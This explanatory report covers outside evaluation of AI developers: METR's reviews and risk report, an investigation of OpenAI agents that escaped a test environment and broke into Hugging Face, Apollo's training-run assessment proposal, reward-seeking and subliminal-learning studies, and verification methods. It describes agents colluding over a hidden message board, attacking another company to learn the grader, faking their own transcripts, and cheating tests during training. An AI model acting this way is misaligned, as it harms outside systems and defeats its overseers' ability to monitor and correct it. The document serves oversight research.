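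METR learned less when it asked which results would count as High. OpenAI first said that it made a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance, but it did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI moved a threshold after seeing a result, but an outsider who sees only the final classification could not tell if a company had done so.

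METR's discussion of the thresholds originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's early draft and its published paper. During the publication review, OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential, asked METR to delete the reference. METR did so and disclosed the deletion, but readers cannot know whether the differences mattered.

### Four companies in the Frontier Risk Report

A review of one model leaves out whatever else a company is using internally. In late 2025, METR (2025) described a plan to regularly assess whole companies. The first result, published in May 2026, was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

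Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, whereas OpenAI had the right to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

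METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It based this partly on a fact about the models' design that only the companies could provide. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), none of the four models can carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out, so monitors that read the reasoning have a good chance of catching a complicated plan. METR could partly check this by testing the models on four benchmarks with the reasoning turned off.

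The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. This claim is harder to test, and it could be true even if a company's graders had seen the reasoning by accident, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI.

METR acknowledges that a company could leave the exercise silently at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. A company could therefore read METR's private findings about it and withdraw without the public ever learning that it had taken part. All four named companies stayed, but the published report would look the same if others had joined and left. Companies with bad results have the most reason to leave, so the published sample could be better than the industry as a whole.

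The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR depends on good relations with the companies, which influenced both the option of silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

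One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is a fair description of a voluntary arrangement, but METR still published the unwelcome conclusion that agents inside these companies could plausibly go rogue on a small scale. The concessions probably limited information about individual companies more than they affected this overall conclusion. The public report does not identify which of the four companies has the worst monitoring.

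### Where the process facts came from

| Method | Process facts that emerged | What METR could not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Incidents during OpenAI's internal use | Whether training had put pressure on the reasoning; why the model cheated |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Possible pressure on Opus 4's reasoning; gaps in a scan of training tasks; changed survey answers | Estimates of computing power; most checklist answers |
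| Review of gpt-oss experiments | Fine-tuning data and tasks; how OpenAI responded to each recommendation | The thresholds for High and when OpenAI set them |
| Frontier Risk Report | Limits on unwritten reasoning; internal use and monitoring of AI | Whether graders had seen the reasoning by accident; whether the companies had left anything out |

The developers supplied all the facts in the middle column, in documents or in answers to METR's questions. METR's own tests helped it decide what to ask and whether an answer was plausible. This approach works well for catching honest mistakes if someone at the company can find the truth and is willing to look for it, but it offers little protection against a developer that wants to mislead.

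Checking some of the unverified claims would require little additional access. For example, METR could have read a random sample of grader inputs, as Redwood did, but the company would have had to let METR choose the sample.

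## The Hugging Face break-in: outsiders investigate OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its earlier reviews, METR had mostly assessed what a model might do. This time the harm had already happened, and OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records.

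An agent here is one copy of a model working through one task with tools such as a command line. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal server. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

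### Who noticed first

OpenAI's staff saw early signs but did not understand them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that it did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the shared server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Those leading the response to the crash did not know about the message board.

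Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files only after another alert on 19 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

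Hugging Face detected the attack without access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have detected it sooner, because it had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### What METR asked for and what it got

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. The main questions are what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. Investigators would need to run the models, read full transcripts and interview staff, and the work could take weeks or months.

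The next day METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on a much smaller inquiry. It covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last. The agreement left out three questions that METR had proposed: how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

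OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation therefore left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure.

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run the models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind most of the attack |
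| Full transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 July or later |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| An explanation of how training led to the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had blocked access to the main model after the incident and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out some simple experiments. For example, investigators could not run the model with only solvable tasks, or without the message board, to see whether it still attacked anyone.

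### How more data changed the findings

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. At their request, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. The investigators warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

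OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August. They then worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30%. For a third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these.

The extra data let the investigators correct some basic mistakes. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators also didn't learn until that visit that agents had succeeded in faking parts of their own transcripts.

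To check how complete the final set of transcripts was, Wijk and colleagues searched it for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. They found a definite or likely author for 99. Allowing for sampling error, the set included transcripts from the agents that wrote at least 95% of messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the activity on the board. This was a better check than METR had in its earlier reviews, where it often had to take the company's word that nothing important was missing. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, and the check could not reveal agents that had never posted.

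### AI tools that read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. OpenAI provided free use of the model, worth about $400,000. The AI tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One tool left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

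GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agents they described. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The tool's summary did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second tool review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either tool was lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if one had been.

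This weakens the report's negative findings more than its positive ones. A quotation in which an agent plans to cheat is good evidence however the investigators found it. But they also report that agents very rarely reasoned about deceiving humans, and a tool that understates misconduct could produce that result even if such reasoning were more common. An earlier search for deception had missed the faked records.

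### What the outsiders added

The two reports, published on the same day, explain the attack differently. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the hidden codes. But the agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the codes.

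An AI tool classified 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It labeled about 60 as mainly interested in the grader and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap. OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also describes the agents' preoccupation with the grader. Which motive was stronger matters for finding the cause, because the rewards that teach a model to look up answers may differ from those that teach it to fool its grader.

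The outsiders also found that many agents knew the attack was outside their task, and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The reports seem to conflict on the faked records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made an action or its result look different from what really happened. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that the logs correctly recorded whatever the agents' tools returned, even when that output was false, but the transcripts would still mislead an investigator. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI behaviour as carefully as their most critical security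 systems.

### What only OpenAI could report

OpenAI searched the records of millions of model runs, including runs from training, which the outsiders never saw. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to access it, copied it and earned a reward. In one of the training runs, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply, although its overall rate stayed about the same.

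OpenAI also knew which ExploitGym tasks its models had never solved. There were 198 of these, out of 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The outsiders had only an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into as intended. Tasks without a solution are a fault in the test, and the evidence for this cause is stronger than for any other proposed in either report.

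### What neither report explains

The agents got stuck because they were given impossible tasks, but they could have stopped and reported that the tasks were broken. To explain why they attacked another company instead, someone would have to show what the agents had learned in training. OpenAI said only that rewards for probing the training environment "may have contributed" to the main model's behaviour in the test.

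The rise in cheating during training fits that explanation, but it could also have happened because the model was becoming more capable and so finding more ways to cheat. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could repeat part of the training without the faulty rewards, or compare checkpoints from before and after the cheating became common. It did not report doing either.

The origin of the message board is also uncertain. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised from this to unofficial channels. The main model had also trained during May and June, when agents were already using an earlier board, so it may have learned to look for one. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the outsiders that collaboration training could explain why agents took orders from each other. The outsiders could not follow this up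 because it was out of scope, and OpenAI redacted some of what they had written about how the main model was trained and used.

The evidence about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, which was probably fairly candid, since the agents wrote openly about cheating and a search found none that planned to falsify its reasoning. But the outsiders could not check whether graders had seen this model's reasoning during training, as had happened with other OpenAI models.

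### Was it independent?

Critics argued in online discussions that the investigation should not count as independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and the AI tools, and could redact the result. The investigators' access to future incidents also depends on OpenAI's goodwill. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that official transport accident investigators have.

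Some criticisms went too far. The investigation covered the period from 26 June, not from 7 July as one critic wrote, though the investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. OpenAI could redact only non-public information, not anything it disliked, but this limit made little difference in practice because nearly everything the investigators learned was non-public. For example, OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest.

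Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. But they stood by their substantive conclusions and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those they noted. They praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and for inviting them back when their data proved inadequate.

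The restricted scope probably limited the investigation more than the redactions did. Readers can see where the investigators marked deletions, and the published findings are hardly flattering to OpenAI. But the investigators had agreed not to ask a question about training, so even full editorial freedom would not have let them answer it. Relations between OpenAI and its outside evaluators have since become more strained. In October, the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about communication with METR.

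### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

In September METR announced an inquiry into the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. By 5 November it had published nothing from the inquiry, which is unsurprising because METR's own proposal allows weeks or months for such work. For now, the public has mainly Anthropic's own assessment of why its models broke in.

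## Apollo Research's proposal to assess training runs

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had agreed not to ask what OpenAI's agents had learned in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls for outsiders to routinely study what models learn in training. In a training-run assessment, an evaluator analyses the fine-tuning and RL that lead up to a release, as well as the resulting model. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal.

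### When a test of the finished model fails

Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't want and hides its intentions or abilities. A scheming model escapes detection at the end of training only if it is good at judging when it can misbehave unnoticed and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Training can make the reasoning hard to follow even if the model doesn't obscure it on purpose.

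Even if both conditions hold, assessing the training run helps only if scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo thinks this is likely but is "very uncertain". A plausible argument for it is that a model that has only just learned to play along with its graders probably has to reason about this in writing, and will sometimes misjudge when someone is watching. Further training penalises those misjudgements, so the model could learn to scheme more carefully. If training also rewards short reasoning, the model may stop writing that reasoning down.

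Apollo argues that assessments would be worth having even if this were merely plausible. That is reasonable if they add little burden, which might be the case because evaluators could study a training run while it is still going on, whereas tests of a finished model can delay its release.

### What the evaluator would receive

| Tier | What the developer hands over | What the evaluator can find | What could leak |
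|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of checkpoints | The checkpoints, with their raw chains of thought | When a behaviour appeared and disappeared | Reasoning text, which competitors could use to train their own models |
| Inspection of data | Fine-tuning examples, RL tasks, graders and records of the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and where | Valuable data, and details of how the company trains |
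| Review of decisions | A log of what staff noticed during training and how they responded | How often staff repaired a behaviour, and by what means | Some details of methods, which the company could redact |

Some of this material is valuable only in bulk. A competitor would need a large number of chains of thought to train a model on them, so the developer can have evaluators work on the developer's computers and limit how much data leaves. Other secrets, such as a model's design or the source of its RL tasks, fit into a sentence or two. Technical barriers cannot stop an evaluator from remembering those, so the usual protection is a nondisclosure agreement.

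Developers could start with checkpoint tests immediately. In the simplest form, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the transcripts. Direct access to the checkpoints is better because it lets the evaluator follow up on surprising answers.

Inspecting training data exposes the most private information, so Apollo suggests piloting it on an old training run, or on only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Another option is for the evaluator to write instructions for a grading model, which the developer would run on its data and then report the scores. This keeps the data private, but the evaluator would probably still need to see some of it to improve the instructions, and would have to trust the reported scores.

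### A habit that disappears before release

To see what each tier adds, suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints while training a coding model with RL. On an evaluator's programming tasks, the first three never cheat. The fourth cheats in 5% of attempts, the fifth in 20% and the sixth in 30%. Staff notice and intervene, and the rate falls to 10% at the seventh checkpoint and 2% at the eighth. The last two never cheat, and the developer releases the tenth.

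An evaluator who has only the tenth checkpoint finds nothing wrong, while one who has all ten can see cheating rise and fall and can also compare what the model did with what it wrote. If admissions of cheating disappear from the reasoning at the seventh checkpoint but the model still cheats in one attempt in ten, it has probably learned to stop mentioning cheating before it stopped doing it. That would be a good reason to test the tenth checkpoint much harder.

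The evaluator needs enough checkpoints to detect a habit that the model shows for only part of the training run. If the habit lasts for a tenth of the run and the checkpoints are a fifth of the run apart, there is only about an even chance that any of them will show it.

To find out whether training ever rewarded the cheating, the evaluator inspects the data from training between the third and sixth checkpoints. Checkpoint tests cannot establish this, because they use different tasks from the ones the model trained on. In one group of training tasks, the model could edit the tests it was supposed to pass, and the grader gave full reward when it did. A single broken grader like this is fairly easy to fix, but a slight advantage for cheating spread over hundreds of tasks would be much harder. Apollo worries that developers under pressure will be too quick to decide that they have the easier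 problem.

The reason for the fall is in the log of decisions. Staff carried on from the sixth checkpoint and fine-tuned the model on examples of honest work. They tried three sets of examples and stopped when their monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, no longer raised alarms. If they had instead repaired the grader and resumed from the third checkpoint, the released model would never have learned the habit.

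### How repairs can hide a problem

Each of those repairs was a sensible response to a warning, but staff kept the one that stopped the monitor's warnings. A repair can stop the warnings by removing the habit or by removing only the signs of it.

Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of removing a bad habit, a 10% chance of merely hiding it from the monitor and a 60% chance of doing neither. If staff make one attempt per habit, 10% of habits end up hidden. If they keep trying until the monitor stops flagging the habit, the share rises to 10/(30 + 10), or 25%. A developer that does this for ten habits has a 94% chance of hiding at least one.

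The effect is similar to that of the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in which graders saw the model's reasoning. Here, however, staff do the selecting, so hiding the reasoning from graders does not prevent this effect.

Leaving a model's bad behavior uncorrected would be worse. A developer can reduce the problem by setting some tests aside and never using them to choose a fix. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much use of test results to choose fixes is acceptable. A log would at least let an outsider count the attempted fixes.

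### Reward-seeking in the training of o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo and OpenAI, shows what comparing checkpoints can reveal. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When graders reward honesty, a model that is honest for the reward behaves just like one that is honest because its developer wants it to be. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader and measured whether the models' behaviour changed too.

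The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, OpenAI's grader favours one style of Python code and users favour another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. A reward-seeking model should switch styles to match the grader. The documents give users the opposing preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

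They applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run that trained o3's capabilities, without safety training. They tried three pairs of coding styles and set four authorities against one another: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in total. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training progressed. Their preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less consistent on some other tests.

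The researchers then used documents about honesty. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
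| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

To check that the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the cheating version. The method was less successful with a model they had trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

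The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so finding nothing in a new model would not be very reassuring.

The study is good evidence that RL can make a model more reward-seeking, which no test of a single checkpoint could have established. It does not test the assumption behind Apollo's proposal, because reward-seeking was strongest late in the run and an evaluator with only the late checkpoint would have found it. To test that assumption, researchers would have to follow the same model through safety training and see whether the signs of reward-seeking faded while the tendency remained.

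Some evidence suggests that written reasoning can be incomplete during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. An evaluator who read only the reasoning from those episodes would have missed these signs.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, the same team calls for audits of checkpoints during training. Auditors using this method would need to fine-tune a checkpoint dozens of times, so chat access would not be enough. In this study, an OpenAI researcher did most of the training. The team did not identify which RL tasks had taught o3 to favour the grader. Doing so would require the second tier of access, to the tasks and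 rewards.

### Harmless data that carries a trait

Inspecting the data works best when the cause of a fault is visible, like the grader in the invented example or the documents in Anthropic's blind auditing experiment. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where it is not, and called it subliminal learning. In one example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour spread in the same way.

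In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with other preferences. A Qwen model trained on ordinary number lists named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with 78% for one trained on lists from a teacher that favoured him. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish ordinary lists from those of a teacher that favoured pandas, but its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. The effect was uneven, as the student became less likely to choose some animals and a Mistral model showed almost no effect.

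Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model's preference for dolphins passed to student models through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and almost as strongly through paraphrases of text that contradicted the preference.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt, but in 12.9% with no prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that number lists did not carry preferences between Qwen and OLMo models.

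Later results weaken both of these limits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. The effect was usually much weaker between different models. Among students that showed the preference more strongly than every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 2.5 when their designs differed. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) suggests that traits fade or hold steady over repeated generations of models, which would make a runaway build-up less likely.

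Even the same-model case limits what a data inspection can detect, because developers often train a new model on the outputs of its close relatives. An inspector could read every example and find nothing wrong, so they would also need to know which model wrote each set of examples and test that model for unwanted traits.

Another approach is to examine how the data changes a model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, even though the effects of the tasks should differ. The researchers isolate the most consistent change and exaggerate it. In their experiments, the exaggerated model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, although the researchers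 had not specified which trait to look for. The method always picks out some change, whether or not it corresponds to a trait, so someone has to interpret the result. So far they have tested it only on animal preferences.

### Checking that the records are real

All of this assumes the developer hands over the true records. A dishonest developer could leave out a dataset or supply checkpoints from a cleaner run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes "proof-of-training-data", a way for a developer to convince an outsider that particular data produced a particular model.

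The developer gives the outsider the data, the code and the checkpoints. Before training, it must also have computed a random seed from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the data would change the seed and scramble the order, so the developer cannot easily later invent a different dataset that would produce the same model.

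The outsider then checks whether each checkpoint reflects the data that supposedly came just before it. Models remember text best shortly after training on it. For each sampled passage, the outsider calculates

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. The result should jump at the checkpoint that follows the passage. If it does not, the developer may have skipped that data or made up the checkpoint. The outsider can settle doubts by repeating the training between two checkpoints and comparing the weights, with some allowance for small differences between computers.

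With a sample of 1% of the data, the new checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Repeating parts of the training adds to that, but it is the main way to detect data the developer added in secret, since the outsider cannot test for passages nobody has disclosed. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a small version of GPT-2, with 18 stretches of training between checkpoints. If a developer had hidden extra data in one of the 18, an outsider who repeated three at random would have a one-in-six chance of picking it. A large addition also makes the weights change unusually fast, which shows where to look, but a small one, such as the few examples needed to plant a backdoor, would probably go unnoticed.

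The method's biggest gap is that it does not apply to RL. The developer has to finalize the data before training starts, but in RL the model produces much of the data during training. The method could therefore help check a claim that no test questions were in the pretraining data, but not a claim about GPT-4o's rewards or about what Anthropic's graders could see. The outsider also needs confidential data and hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

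Cryptography could in principle remove the need to show anyone the data. A developer would publish a fingerprint of its data and weights, called a commitment, and then a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed model. Auditors can later ask questions about the data or the model and receive answers with proofs that they are correct.

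The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a modest run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one processor. The paper also discusses hardware that certifies what it has run, which is much faster but requires trust in the manufacturer.

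Some researchers have responded by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as a proof of training, but the system proves a result claim. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test material, and the developer proves how well that checkpoint does on it. The main calculations for a model with 13 billion weights take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. This could be useful in checkpoint tests, because a developer that committed to each checkpoint when saving it could not swap in a better-behaved one after seeing the tests. But the proof would not show how the developer had trained the checkpoint.

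Even a complete proof of training would show only that the developer ran the code it declared. If that code contained a faulty grader, the proof would confirm that the grader had run as written, and someone would still have to read the code to find the fault. The log of decisions is harder to verify because there is no computation to repeat. Staff could send an outsider a fingerprint of each entry on the day they wrote it, which would prevent them from later rewriting the log without being detected. The outsider could learn about an unlogged repair only by noticing an unexplained change between checkpoints or hearing about it from an employee.

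## Evaluators inside the companies: access, publication rights and legal duties

An evaluator who works inside a company can learn from its staff about a repair that nobody logged. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work on the premises with access meant to be close to an employee's. The terms differ considerably, and they determine which faults an evaluator can find and how much the public will hear about them.

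### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

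The exception for architecture could matter because METR's Frontier Risk Report relied partly on the companies' word that their models could not reason at length without writing the reasoning down. If a later Claude model could do so, METR would need Anthropic to disclose it.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. These terms are much better than those for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post.

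METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may later give it more access and more freedom to publish. Readers should therefore treat its review differently from METR's work, even though both groups are outside organisations with no stake in the result.

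Anthropic's other named evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's criteria are that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets the condition on financial dependence more easily because it takes no payment for its assessments. A firm that builds a large business on evaluating AI companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

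METR has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Nobody could measure this by testing Claude from outside the company.

### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI had tried something similar on a smaller scale in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms, which were stricter than Anthropic's in almost every respect.

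| | OpenAI's pilot | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six |
| Dates | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | From October 2026 |
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| Working conditions | Escorted on site, with devices that never left the premises | Company hardware and office space |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Anthropic can redact only in narrow, predefined categories |
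| Right to disclose redactions | No | Yes |

The two researchers found several weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A test of the model alone could not have revealed these weaknesses, because the monitoring system is separate from the model.

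OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. Because the researchers could not independently disclose redactions, readers of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything important. An evaluator with the right to disclose redactions can warn readers that the evidence is incomplete, even if the missing evidence stays secret. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

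### OpenAI's four assessors

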